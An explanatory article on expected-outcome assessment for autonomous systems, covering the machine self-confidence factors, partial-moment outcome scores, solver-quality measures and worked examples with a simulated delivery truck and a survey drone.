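# Expected-outcome assessment: judging whether the possible outcomes of an autonomous system's policy are acceptable

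## Why an optimal policy can still have unacceptable outcomes

Expected-outcome assessment is a method for deciding whether an autonomous system is fit for a particular task. An evaluator takes the system's way of choosing actions as given, estimates the range of results it can produce, and compares that range with a standard of acceptability that is separate from the system's goal. The method comes from robotics research on machines that report the limits of their own competence to a supervisor, but it can apply to anything that acts under uncertainty, such as an insulin pump or a software agent.

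A separate standard for acceptable outcomes is necessary because planning software usually searches for the policy with the highest average reward. That policy can still lead to disaster more often than the system's owner or a passer-by would tolerate.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (for a vehicle, its possible locations), the actions available in each state, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and a reward, which is a number expressing how good or bad each step is. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

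A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each state. The total reward that the system collects in one run of the task is the return. Because chance enters at every step, the same policy yields different returns on different runs. The value function V gives the average return that a policy can expect from a state s onwards. Planners commonly discount later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for only γ^t of its face value, where γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

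V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The symbol E stands for the average over all the ways a run can unfold. An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state, and a solver is an algorithm that searches for such a policy. For small problems, a solver can find the optimum exactly using value iteration, which revises the estimates for every state and action until they stop changing. Larger problems require approximations such as Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current state and examines only part of the state space.

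The outcome distribution is the set of possible results of following a policy, with their probabilities. A result may be a return, a delay, a collision or any other measurable event. The value function reduces this distribution to one average. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, object that the average may give no information about the spread of outcomes, the worst of them, or the small chance of a very large loss, all of which matter to people who decide under uncertainty.

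### Two routes

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take one of two routes. Route A always has a return of 4. Route B has a return of 10 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 thieves capture the vehicle, for a return of −40. The average return on B is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 9 − 4 = 5.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible returns | 4 | 10 or −40 |
| Average return | 4 | 5 |
| Runs that end in capture | 0% | 10% |
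| Within a limit of 2% on captures | Yes | No |

The optimal policy takes route B, and thieves capture the vehicle one time in ten. The calculation is correct, since the probabilities are accurate and the solver found the policy with the highest expected reward.

Now suppose that the owner accepts capture in at most 2% of runs. By this standard, A is acceptable and B is not, and choosing A lowers the average return by 1. If roadworks then close route A, B is still the optimal policy because it is the best one available, but it is also still unacceptable. The right decision is to decline the task. A policy can do this only if the designer has included staying at the depot among the actions, with a suitable reward. In the delivery problem that Israelsen and colleagues use, a human dispatcher makes this decision and can approve or cancel a run before it starts.

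A designer can make the vehicle choose route A by raising the penalty for capture, but the penalty needed depends on every other number in the problem. If the penalty is x, the average return on B is 9 − 0.1x, which falls below A's return of 4 once x exceeds 50. A penalty of 60 would therefore send the vehicle down route A. Designers routinely make such adjustments; Israelsen and colleagues describe rewards as "algorithmic tuning knobs" which designers turn until the behaviour looks right. But if the reward for a successful trip on B rises from 10 to 20, the average return on B becomes 18 − 6 = 12, even with the penalty of 60. The vehicle then chooses B again, with the same one-in-ten chance of capture. The limit of 2% does not have to be revised when the reward changes. If route A is closed, raising the penalty does not make B any safer.

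A minimum average return is no better as a standard. It cannot accept A and reject B, because B's average of 5 meets any minimum that A's 4 meets. The scale of the rewards is also arbitrary. Doubling every reward raises the averages to 8 and 10 but changes neither the choice of route nor the risk of capture. Israelsen and colleagues point out that infinitely many such adjustments leave a system's behaviour unchanged, which makes it hard to say what value would be good enough. Some planners accept the limit itself as a constraint and search only among policies that satisfy it, but someone still has to choose the limit and check that the policy respects it.

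The two routes are invented, but the same effect appears in a fuller simulation. Israelsen and colleagues simulated a delivery truck chased by a gang, running an optimal policy 10,000 times. In the typical case they plot, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck reached its goal. Because the solver had found the exact optimum, they attributed the result to the road network and the starting positions.

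### Three causes of a bad result

A capture rate of 10% can come about in different ways, and the repair depends on which of them applies.

The reward may not match what the owner wants. If the right penalty for a capture is 100 for the owner and the designer wrote 40, the true average on route B is 9 − 10 = −1, and A is the better route by the owner's measure. The solver has maximised the wrong quantity, and the designer should correct the reward.

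The solver may have produced a poor solution. If a third route, C, always gave a reward of 6, it would be better than both of the others, but a solver that stopped searching too early might never evaluate it and might choose B instead. In this case the reward is fine, and the system needs more computing time or a better algorithm.

The task may also be hard or risky even when the solver has found an optimal policy, as when B is the only road open. More computing will not help. The owner can change the task (for example, by sending the truck at another hour), accept the risk, or decline the task.

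Outcome assessment finds the same capture rate in all of these cases, one run in ten against a limit of one in fifty. That is enough to withhold approval, but it doesn't show what needs repair. Israelsen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two policies for the same road network, one from a solver that had finished and one from a solver that had not. Every return of the policy from the unfinished solver fell below zero. Its outcome score, a number from −1 to 1 that summarises how the returns compare with a threshold, dropped to −1, which is also the score for a road network where escape is impossible.

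They conclude that outcome assessment needs a separate measure of solver quality, and that the assessment can be trusted only as far as the solver is good. This seems too strong for deciding whether to deploy a given policy, since a policy that usually fails is unfit for use whatever the reason. The caution does apply to anyone who infers from a poor score that the task is too hard, because a better solver might have found a policy that succeeds.

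In *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) compare solver quality to an athlete's ability and outcome assessment to the athlete's view of how the game will end. An excellent player may be so far behind that winning is nearly impossible, and a weak and naive player may misjudge the likely result altogether.

An evaluator can detect a misstated reward only by measuring something other than the reward, such as the number of captures. If the owner had instead asked for an average return of at least 4, and computed it with the mistaken figure of 40 for a capture, route B would have passed.

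### Machine self-confidence and its five factors

The idea that a machine should report its own fitness for a task took shape around 2015, when Hutchins and colleagues coined the term "machine self-confidence" for an indicator that alerts users to gaps in a system's abilities. Designers set the indicator's values by hand, based on where they knew the system was likely to fail. *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, a symposium volume published the same year by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), has papers on topics as varied as robots that pick parts from bins, flight control that learns, and language understanding. In 2016, Sweet and colleagues introduced a method for planning systems that considered both the probability of success and the uncertainty about that probability.

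The research that gave outcome assessment its name began at the University of Colorado Boulder. In 2016, Matthew Aitken wrote a master's thesis there on machine self-confidence, and he and his colleagues proposed five factors of competence in a workshop paper. The framework became known as Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC). According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022), FaMSeC improves on Hutchins's work because the system computes its assessment from information it already has after setting up and solving the task. Experts no longer need to assign a value in advance to every situation the machine could meet.

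In the terms of the 2024 paper, the factors are these:

- *Alignment with user intent*: whether the system has translated the user's wishes into the right task and reward.
- *Model and data validity*: whether the model of the task is a good enough stand-in for the real world.
- *Solver quality*: whether the solver's approximations suit the task.
- *Expected outcome assessment*: whether the results that the policy can produce are acceptable.
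- *Historical performance and experience*: what earlier attempts at the same or similar tasks suggest about this one.

In the paper, outcome assessment means judging whether "the sets of possible events, rewards, costs, utilities, etc." attached to a decision "lead to desirable outcomes". The paper adds that a system may understand a task perfectly, find the best possible solution, and still be unable to avoid undesirable states along the way. Unlike the remaining factors, which mostly concern how the system reaches a result, outcome assessment concerns the result itself.

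Aitken's method for computing this factor assumed that all the others were perfect. Israelsen and colleagues explained in 2018 that this meant a correct model, a correctly understood reward, an optimal policy and previous experience of the task, so the score reflected only the difficulty of the task. The method avoided the problem of telling causes apart by ruling out every other cause in advance. Israelsen and colleagues then relaxed one assumption and developed a measure of solver quality. By 2024 they had ways to compute outcome assessment and solver quality, and they described the other factors as harder to quantify. If a policy fails its outcome standard and the solver appears sound, there is still no settled calculation for distinguishing a misstated reward from a dangerous task, so a person has to investigate.

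People must also set the standard for acceptable outcomes. For the delivery truck, Israelsen and colleagues suggest a minimum rate of successful deliveries, an acceptable fraction of damaged goods, or an acceptable number of police tickets and complaints. The evaluator might be the dispatcher, the owner of the business or a city official, and there is no reason to expect them to choose the same limit. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their approach, that ensuring that evaluators know enough to set a standard, and set it without bias, could be a major undertaking.

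### How many runs a verdict needs

In the example of the two routes, the chance of capture was given. An evaluator normally has to estimate such a chance by running the policy many times, in a simulator or in the world, and counting the failures. Each simulated run is called a rollout.

Few runs give weak evidence, even when all of them go well. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator can look for the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

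p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of this many runs would have no failures. Dividing 3 by the number of runs is a quick way to get nearly the same answer.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
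| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An evaluator who tried route B 25 times would have about a 7% chance (0.9^25) of seeing no capture, so 25 clean runs don't rule out the risk on that route. To support a limit of 2% on the risk of capture, the evaluator needs 149 runs without a capture. A limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995.

Rejecting a bad policy takes far fewer runs than approving a good one. On average, 50 runs on route B produce five captures. If the true rate were only 2%, five or more captures in 50 runs would occur about three times in a thousand, so 50 runs will often be enough to reject B. A strict test also rejects policies that should pass. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% is well within the 2% limit, yet it would get through 149 runs without a failure only about 22% of the time. An evaluator who wants to approve such policies has to plan for more runs and allow for some failures. One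 failure raises the number of runs needed to support the 2% limit from 149 to 236.

The system's own estimate cannot replace these runs, at least with current language-model agents. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that agents based on Google's Gemini, when asked after the attempt, estimated their chance of success at 77%, but they succeeded only 22% of the time.

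The formula also depends on what counts as a run. A thousand trips over the same map on the same dry afternoon may provide good evidence about that map but very little about the next town in the rain. Runs that share a hidden fault are not independent, so the effective number of tests may be far smaller than the count. Rollouts make large numbers of runs practical, since computation grows only in proportion to their number and length, but the resulting bound applies to failures in the simulator. If the simulator's thieves are slower than the real ones, 2,995 clean rollouts do not establish a capture rate below 1 in 1,000 on the road. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that self-assessment generally has this weakness, because the data come largely from the system's own version of the task, which may be wrong from the start.

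## A simulated delivery truck: scoring the distribution of rewards

Israelsen and colleagues worked out outcome assessment in most detail for the delivery truck. They turned the distribution of a policy's returns into a single score, then computed that score on easy and hard road networks and with good and bad solvers. The task is small enough that readers can check much of the reasoning by hand, including some cases in which the score is misleading.

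### The task and its threshold

The truck carries doughnuts through a road network to a destination while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it and steal the cargo. At each time step the truck can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. Roadside sensors give imperfect information about the gang's position, so in the full problem the truck may have to choose between a slow route that lets it locate the gang first and a quick one where it might run into the gang. For their calculations, Israelsen and colleagues assume that the truck always knows where the gang is, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP. Chance still affects both vehicles. In some experiments, the truck reaches the intersection it is heading for with a probability of only 0.7, and otherwise ends up at a different neighbouring one.

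The truck receives −100 for each time step on the road, −1000 if the gang catches it, and +1000 if it reaches the goal first. Israelsen and colleagues assess the total reward over a run and set the threshold z* at 0. A truck that reaches the goal after t steps has a total reward of 1000 − 100t, and a truck that the gang catches has a total of −1000 or less. The truck therefore meets the threshold only if it reaches the goal within ten steps.

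This translation holds only for these rewards. In an earlier version of the problem, which Israelsen and colleagues published in 2018, a robot vehicle escorts an important passenger past a pursuer. The rewards for capture and escape are the same as in the delivery truck problem, but each step subtracts only 1. A threshold of 0 would allow 1,000 steps, and an evaluator who wanted the vehicle to escape within ten steps would have to set the threshold at 990.

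The return may also rank outcomes differently than the dispatcher would. If the gang catches the truck after three steps, the return is −1300, but if the truck wanders for 25 steps and then delivers every doughnut, the return is lower, at −1500. The method assumes that a higher value always means a preferable outcome, and Israelsen and colleagues recommend using the return only where the rewards reflect what users prefer. The truck's rewards plausibly do so for short runs but not for long ones.

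### A utility function for the decision to deploy

The outcome score uses the undiscounted total reward rather than the value function the solver has already computed. Israelsen and colleagues reject checking whether that value is high enough, because it is a discounted average on an arbitrary scale. In their solver experiments the discount factor is 0.90 or 0.95, and even at 0.95 a reward ten steps ahead counts for only about 60% of its undiscounted value. Discounting is useful for planning, but it doesn't help a dispatcher who wants to know whether the doughnuts will arrive.

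In place of the value function, Israelsen and colleagues use a "meta-utility", which measures how useful it is to give the task to this system, considering what the system achieves when it pursues its own goal. The truck's own utility function ranks its possible actions. The meta-utility is for whoever decides whether the truck should set out, and it compares the whole distribution of results with the results that an evaluator wants. They also require the meta-utility to rise when expected reward rises, as the value function does.

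An economist could object that a second utility function is redundant because, in expected utility theory, a person's utility function already includes their attitude to risk. If the owner dreads a capture, then a capture has a very low utility, and the owner would by definition choose the policy with the highest expected utility. A further test could only confirm that choice or contradict the owner's preferences.

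Israelsen and colleagues' description of rewards as tuning knobs amounts to a reply to the objection, though they do not discuss it in this form. They chose the truck's rewards arbitrarily, for illustration. A penalty that someone adjusted until the truck drove sensibly does not measure the owner's loss from a capture. It also leaves out things that matter to other evaluators, such as the complaints a city official would count.

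The reply answers the objection, which assumes a utility function that designers rarely have. But it also counts against how Israelsen and colleagues apply their method to the truck. If the rewards are only tuning devices, it is questionable to compare their total with a standard of acceptability. A designer who changes the rewards will change the score, even if the truck drives as before.

### From prospect theory to partial moments

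To rate a distribution in a way that resembles human judgement, Israelsen and colleagues start from cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. The theory describes risky choices with two functions. One converts each outcome into a felt gain or loss relative to a reference point, and losses usually count for more than gains of the same size. The other converts probabilities into the weights people give them, which are typically too high for rare and extreme outcomes. The value of a gamble is the weighted sum of its felt gains and losses. If both functions leave their inputs unchanged, this sum is the average outcome.

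The difficulty is that an evaluator would have to estimate both functions for every user. Israelsen and colleagues therefore turn to a simpler tool from finance, partial moments, which analysts use to rate the returns of portfolios. Spooner and Savani (2020), in *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints*, define partial moments as probability-weighted deviations above or below a target. With z for the outcome, z* for the threshold and α for the order of the moment, the definitions are

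UPM = E[(z − z*)^α], counting only outcomes above z*

LPM = E[(z* − z)^α], counting only outcomes below z*

Outcomes on the other side of the threshold add nothing to the sum, but they still count in the total probability. At order 0, the moments are the probabilities of landing above and below the threshold. At order 1, they are the average excess and shortfall. At order 2, the distances are squared, so a shortfall of 10 counts a hundred times as much as a shortfall of 1. When the threshold is the mean, the second-order lower moment is the semi-variance. Spooner and Savani quote Harry Markowitz, the economist who founded portfolio theory, as preferring the semi-variance to ordinary variance because it counts only adverse deviations.

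Israelsen and colleagues choose order 1, because people without technical training can understand an average gain and an average loss. They also think that order 0 is too coarse in general, since it ignores how far a system exceeds or misses the standard. The ratio R = UPM/LPM runs from 0, when every outcome falls short, to infinity, when none does. To put it on a bounded scale they apply a logistic function to its logarithm:

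score = 2/(1 + e^(−k log R)) − 1

The number k is positive and sets how steeply the score changes near R = 1. Since e^(−k log R) is the same as R^(−k), the expression simplifies, and at k = 1 it becomes

score = (UPM − LPM)/(UPM + LPM)

To compute the score, an evaluator runs the policy many times and records how far each return lies above or below the threshold. Five invented runs with the truck's rewards are enough to show the arithmetic:

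| Result | Return | Excess over 0 | Shortfall from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal after 4 steps | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Goal after 6 steps | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Goal after 8 steps | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Capture after 3 steps | −1300 | 0 | 1300 |
| Capture after 5 steps | −1500 | 0 | 1500 |
| Average | −320 | 240 | 560 |

The score is (240 − 560)/(240 + 560) = −0.4. The truck arrived in three of the five runs, but the score is negative because the captures lie much further below the threshold than the arrivals lie above it.

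This formula retains little of prospect theory. Israelsen and colleagues point out that the ratio can reproduce typical prospect-theory utilities if the upper and lower moments have different orders, but they use the same order for both to avoid mixing units. As a result, a gain of 10 and a loss of 10 have equal weight, and an even chance of either scores 0. Tversky and Kahneman found that people typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, so most would decline that gamble.

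The formula is easy to compute once a policy exists, but using partial moments to find a policy is harder. Spooner and Savani train a system to earn a high return while keeping the lower partial moment within a limit. Learning algorithms usually build up their estimates one step at a time, but the shortfall of a whole run is not the sum of the shortfalls at each step. If the truck spends six steps on the road and then reaches the goal, it has six shortfalls of 100 each, although the run ends at +400 with no shortfall. Spooner and Savani prove that the sum of the separate shortfalls is never less than the true one, and they train on that upper bound. An evaluator who has complete rollouts can measure the shortfall directly.

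The term "Omega ratio" has two meanings. Israelsen and colleagues use it for the ratio at order 0, which is the odds of landing above the threshold. In finance, it means the ratio at order 1, which Con Keating and William Shadwick introduced in 2002. They wrote it as the area above the cumulative distribution curve to the right of the threshold, divided by the area below the curve to the left of it. These areas equal the average excess and the average shortfall. For an even chance of +25 or −5 and a threshold of 0, the ratio is 1 at order 0 and 5 at order 1.

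### Easier and harder road networks

In the 10,000 runs described in the previous section, captures slightly outnumbered deliveries. The histogram of returns has two peaks, one for deliveries and one for captures. The average return lies between them, so it is not typical of either kind of run. The score was below 0.

A few more deliveries would not have made the score positive. If every delivery takes five steps, for a return of +500, and every capture comes after three steps, for a return of −1300, the excess and the shortfall balance only when the truck arrives in 72% of runs. If it arrives in 49%, the score is about −0.46.

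Israelsen and colleagues then compared three road networks with the same rewards and threshold, running an optimal policy for each network 1,000 times. On the first network, the truck cannot reach the goal without being intercepted, so every return is below the threshold and the score is at its minimum. The second has a few paths to the goal, but the truck succeeds only if the gang moves the wrong way. The third has several escape routes and paths to the goal, and its score is much higher. Because the policy is optimal in each case, the differences in score come from the roads and the starting positions. A dispatcher is meant to use the score to decide which routes to send the truck on and which to hold it back from.

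The rewards also affect what the comparison measures. A truck that avoids the gang still loses 100 per step, so the optimal policy takes risks to finish sooner. Israelsen and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the truck's ability to reach the goal quickly and does not separately measure its ability to evade the gang. If a designer removed the time penalty, every delivery would earn +1000 and every capture −1000. A threshold of 0 would then require only that the truck arrive uncaught, however long it took.

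A broader check used 500 randomly generated networks with 8 to 35 intersections. Israelsen and colleagues discarded 159 of them, either because the truck started next to the goal or the gang or because the roads were too dense for people to read easily. The maps had to be readable because they were also used in a trial with human supervisors. For each of the remaining 341 networks, they plotted the outcome score against a solver-quality score and marked whether one simulated delivery succeeded. Successes were more common where both scores were high, but some deliveries failed on networks with high scores and some succeeded by luck on networks with low scores.

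They made this plot after settling the formulas, so they could not have adjusted the formulas to fit it. The plot is still modest evidence. One run per network cannot show whether a particular score was accurate, and they counted a run as a success if its return was at least 0, the threshold built into the score. The runs also came from the simulator that produced the scores, so the plot shows that the score summarises the simulator's results reasonably well, but not how a real truck would perform.

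### When the solver is at fault

The unfinished solver from the previous section, whose policy scored −1, was working on the easiest of the three networks. On that network, a truck with a finished policy had several good ways to reach the goal.

To detect such cases, Israelsen and colleagues compare the system's solver with a "trusted" one that has more time, memory or processing power. They compare the returns from the two solvers' policies, because the policies themselves may not cover the same states. A policy that covers more states is also not necessarily better, since stopping value iteration too early gives a poor policy that covers every state.

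Their measure of the difference between the two distributions of returns, P and Q, is the Hellinger distance H:

H² = 1 − ∫ √(P(r)Q(r)) dr

H is 0 when the two solvers' distributions of returns are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It doesn't show which solver is better, so Israelsen and colleagues attach a plus or minus sign according to which has the higher average return. H can also be close to 1 when the difference in returns is trivial. This happens if, for example, one solver's returns cluster tightly around 1 and the other's around 2, but returns on other tasks range from −1000 to 1000. The researchers therefore multiply H by √f, where f is the difference between the averages divided by that range. A logistic function converts the result to a scale from 0 to 2, on which 1 means that the solver matches the trusted one.

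The printed formulas may need correcting before anyone implements them. The later paper subtracts the system's average from the trusted solver's, which would give a worse solver a score above 1. The 2018 paper by Israelsen and colleagues subtracts in the correct order. Both papers also divide by 5 inside the logistic function, and both describe the score as levelling off when the signed distance is near 1 or −1. Dividing by 5 gives a score of only 1.10 at a distance of 1, but multiplying by 5 gives 1.99, which fits their description.

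They tested the measure by varying how many steps ahead a tree search looked. On a network with 13 intersections, where the trusted solver was a search of depth 9, searches of depth 6 to 10 did about as well as the trusted solver, and searches of depth 1 to 3 did much worse. On a network with 45 intersections, where the trusted depth was 25, only depths 22 and 28 came close. Depths 7 and 10, which would have been adequate on the small network, did very badly.

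On the large network, the search of depth 1 scored 0.83, better than every search from depth 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that searches at these depths went far enough ahead to detect the gang but not far enough to find a way past it, so the truck hesitated and accumulated time penalties. More computing can therefore make the outcomes worse before it makes them better. An evaluator who sees a poor score and gives the solver a little more time may wrongly conclude that the task is hopeless.

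The trusted solver is usually too slow to run on the truck, so Israelsen and colleagues trained neural networks to predict its average return and the spread of its returns from only the number of intersections and the probability that the truck moves as intended. They acknowledge that other features of the task, such as the distance to the goal, probably matter too. They also describe each distribution of returns by its mean and standard deviation alone, which they admit is hard to justify for the truck because its returns have two peaks.

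A solver score of 1 means only that a solver is as good as the reference. For the random networks, the reference was a search only three steps deep, chosen because it could handle the widest variety of networks on modest hardware. If the solver and the reference both miss the same escape route, the solver score will be 1 and the outcome score will be low, and the dispatcher will wrongly conclude that the roads are the problem.

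### Rare large losses

Israelsen and colleagues also tried the outcome score on invented distributions with only one or two possible outcomes, keeping the threshold at 0. When every outcome lies above the threshold, the score is 1 regardless of the margin. A truck that always arrived after nine steps, for a return of +100, would therefore score 1, although the researchers describe that score as certainty that the system will vastly exceed the standard. An engineer who wanted a margin of safety could not use the score to distinguish this truck from one that always arrived after two steps.

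They acknowledge that very different distributions can have the same score. A moderately positive score may come from likely small gains and a very unlikely large loss, or from likely small losses and a very unlikely large gain. Some algebra that is not in their paper, but that follows directly from the definitions at order 1, shows how serious this is. Subtracting the average shortfall from the average excess gives the mean minus the threshold. Adding them gives the average distance from the threshold, regardless of direction. The score is therefore

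score = (mean − z*)/(average distance from z*)

For the five runs in the earlier table, this is −320/800 = −0.4, as before. The denominator is never negative, so the sign of the score depends only on the mean. A dispatcher who approves every run with a positive score therefore approves every run whose average return exceeds the threshold, the kind of test the meta-utility was supposed to replace. Only the size of the score adds information. Changing k alters the spacing of the scores but not their signs or order, so it does not help.

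Three more invented gambles show how much the size can leave out. Gamble A yields +1 with probability 0.9 and −3 with probability 0.1. Gamble B yields +1 with probability 0.999 and −333 with probability 0.001. Gamble C yields −1 with probability 0.99 and +297 with probability 0.01. The table applies the same formula, (UPM − LPM)/(UPM + LPM), to moments of different orders. The last row uses order 1 but leaves out losses smaller than 100.

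| Measure (threshold 0) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.98 |
| Score at order 0 | 0.80 | 0.998 | −0.98 |
| Score at order 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score at order 2 | 0 | −0.98 | 0.998 |
| Order 1, losses counted only below −100 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |

At order 1, which Israelsen and colleagues use, all three gambles score 0.5, though few owners would consider them equally acceptable. A loses a little fairly often, B almost never loses but loses heavily when it does, and C loses 99 times in 100.

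Israelsen and colleagues suggest several remedies, including higher orders and separate thresholds for gains and losses. Order 2 exposes the disaster in B, lowering its score to −0.98. But it also gives too much weight to the rare gain in C, so a policy that fails on nearly every run scores close to perfect. Counting only losses below −100 flags B but passes A and C. Order 0 rejects C but rates B even higher than A. An evaluator who cares about both how often and how badly a system fails needs at least two numbers.

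The problem is worse when the evaluator estimates the score from a limited number of runs. In 1,000 runs of gamble B, the chance of never seeing the loss is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the estimated score is then a perfect 1. If the loss occurs once, which is about equally likely, the estimate is 0.5, and if it occurs twice, the estimate is 0.2. Israelsen and colleagues used 1,000 runs for each of the three road networks. That is enough for the truck, because captures are common, but it would not be enough for a system whose failures are rare and very harmful.

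The score also breaks the requirement that it rise whenever expected reward rises. A guaranteed reward of +1 scores 1, while an even chance of +25 or −5 has a mean of 10 but scores only 2/3. The same reversal appears in one of the test problems Spooner and Savani use, which offers a choice between random rewards. One option gives 4 on average but sometimes much less, and another gives 3 on average but never less than 1. With a threshold of 1, only the option with the lower average gets a perfect score.

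The requirement is at fault here. A measure that always rose with expected reward would rank any two policies with different averages exactly as the average does, so there would be no point in computing it. A weaker requirement is enough: the score should not fall when some outcomes improve and none gets worse. The score meets this requirement because such a change cannot lower the average excess or raise the average shortfall.

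A single minimum score does not enforce the same limit on captures for journeys of different lengths. Suppose again that the gang makes its captures after three steps, for a return of −1300, and that the dispatcher will accept capture in at most 2% of runs. On an eight-step journey, a 2% capture rate gives a score of 0.77. If the dispatcher adopts 0.77 as the minimum for all journeys, a five-step journey will pass with a capture rate of almost 5%, because its larger reward for success offsets more of the losses.

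Changing the rewards has the same effect. With a threshold of 0, route B in the previous section scores 0.38. Raising the reward for success from 10 to 20 increases the score to 0.64, although the risk of capture is unchanged. A dispatcher who wants to limit captures should count them directly. Israelsen and colleagues' method allows this because z need not be a reward. They also describe an extension that replaces the return with ranked classes of outcomes.

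## A learning drone on a survey mission: assessing several outcomes separately

Generalised outcome assessment (GOA) extends the outcome score to ranked classes of outcomes. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a simulated drone that has one minute to fly over as many of six survey targets as it can. Before launch, the operator may want to know how much battery the drone will have left, how soon it will reach its first target, and how many targets it will visit. GOA gives each of these outcomes its own threshold and score.

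### From a reward total to ranked outcomes

An operator would struggle to set a threshold on the drone's total reward. The designers chose to award 10 points for each target, and an operator who doesn't know this can't tell whether a threshold of 25 is demanding. Conlon and colleagues expect operators to understand the mission but not the software. Soldiers who fly the Raven, a small portable drone similar to the simulated one, train for only ten days.

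The total also does not show which outcome went wrong. A total slightly above 20 means that the drone visited two targets, but the total is the same whether it reached the first after 15 seconds or after 50. The total does not reflect the battery's remaining charge either. As printed, the reward function adds 0.004 for every second in which the charge is at or above zero, which is every second of the mission, so a drone receives 0.24 whether it finishes with half its charge or none.

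GOA starts from a set of rollouts, as the truck's score does. The evaluator records one outcome from each rollout, such as the number of targets visited, then sorts the possible values into classes, numbers the classes from least to most desirable, and chooses the lowest acceptable class as the threshold z*. For the time to the first target, Conlon and colleagues reversed the scale, so that arriving after 10 seconds ranks above arriving after 20.

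If P(z) is the share of rollouts in class z, the discrete partial moments, in the form that Israelsen and colleagues give, are

dUPM = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z), summed over classes at or above z*

dLPM = Σ (z* − z) P(z), summed over classes below z*

GOA = (dUPM − dLPM)/(dUPM + dLPM)

The upper moment includes an extra 1 because a run that exactly meets the threshold is a success but would otherwise add nothing to it.

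The simplest case has two classes, 0 for failure and 1 for success, with z* = 1. If the drone succeeds with probability P, the upper moment is P, the lower moment is 1 − P, and GOA is 2P − 1, so a drone that succeeds half the time has a GOA of 0.

With more classes, GOA also reflects how far a rollout exceeds or falls short of the threshold. Suppose the operator wants at least three targets, and the drone visits four in 20 of 25 rollouts and one in the other 5. The upper moment is (4 − 3 + 1) × 0.8 = 1.6, the lower moment is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, and GOA is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6. If the drone had visited no targets in those 5 rollouts, GOA would have been 0.45, even though the drone would still have met the threshold in 80% of rollouts.

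The last step converts the score into words for the operator. Scores above 0.5 become "very good", scores from 0.2 to 0.5 "good", scores around 0 "fair", and lower scores "bad" or "very bad". Conlon and colleagues explain "very good" as a high certainty of success, but a drone that fails one time in five also gets this label, because a score of 0.5 corresponds to a success rate of 75% when the only outcomes are success and failure. An owner who accepts failure in at most 2% of runs would need a score of at least 0.96.

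The choice of classes can also change the label, even when the runs and the operator's standard stay the same. Suppose half the runs end with 60% of the battery left and half with 10%, and the operator wants at least 50%. If every percentage point is a class, GOA is −0.57, which is "very bad". If there are only two classes, below 50% and at least 50%, GOA is 0, which is "fair". An operator who sees only the label can't tell which classes were used.

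### The mission and the two winds

The drone is a fixed-wing aircraft with a wingspan of 2.6 metres, simulated in Gazebo, an open-source robotics simulator. Conlon and colleagues flew it with random commands to its control surfaces and motor, and collected 40,000 one-minute trajectories. They trained a neural network on these trajectories as a world model, which predicts the drone's next state from its current state and a command. The state has 18 variables, including position, orientation, speed, wind and battery charge.

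To choose a command, a planner generates random sequences of commands, uses the world model to predict where each would lead, and ranks the predictions by reward. The drone carries out only the first command of the best sequence, and the planner starts again a second later. This procedure is the drone's policy, whereas the truck's policy was a table of actions that a solver had computed in advance.

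A target counts as visited when the drone passes within 25 metres of it. The drone always starts at the same point with a full battery, but its initial orientation and velocity vary. Conlon and colleagues ran 25 rollouts in calm air and 25 in a constant wind of 7.07 metres per second. They kept the missions short to limit the complexity of training, and tuned the battery to last about a minute at full thrust. A real Raven can fly for more than an hour, so the battery results illustrate the method but don't describe any real aircraft's endurance.

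No operator took part in the experiment, so nobody used the scores to approve or cancel a flight. Conlon and colleagues plotted GOA across the whole range of thresholds for each outcome rather than fixing one acceptance standard. The table gives the scores or labels they report at several of these thresholds.

| Standard | Calm air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% battery left | Very good | Very good |
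| At least 40% battery left | Very good | Very bad |
| At least 70% battery left | Very bad | Very bad |
| First target in under 10 seconds | −1 | −1 |
| First target within 20 seconds | Very good | Very good |
| At least three targets | 1 | Fair (−0.2 to 0.2) |
| At least four targets | −1 | Very bad |

The separate scores show which outcomes the wind affects. Wind has little effect on whether the drone reaches its first target within 20 seconds, but it makes a reserve of 40% unlikely and a third target uncertain. In calm air the drone almost always visited exactly three targets, by turning towards the three on its left or the three on its right. In the wind it visited anywhere from none to four, with an average of 2.5. Its score for a standard of four targets was slightly higher in the wind than in calm air, because a few windy runs reached a fourth.

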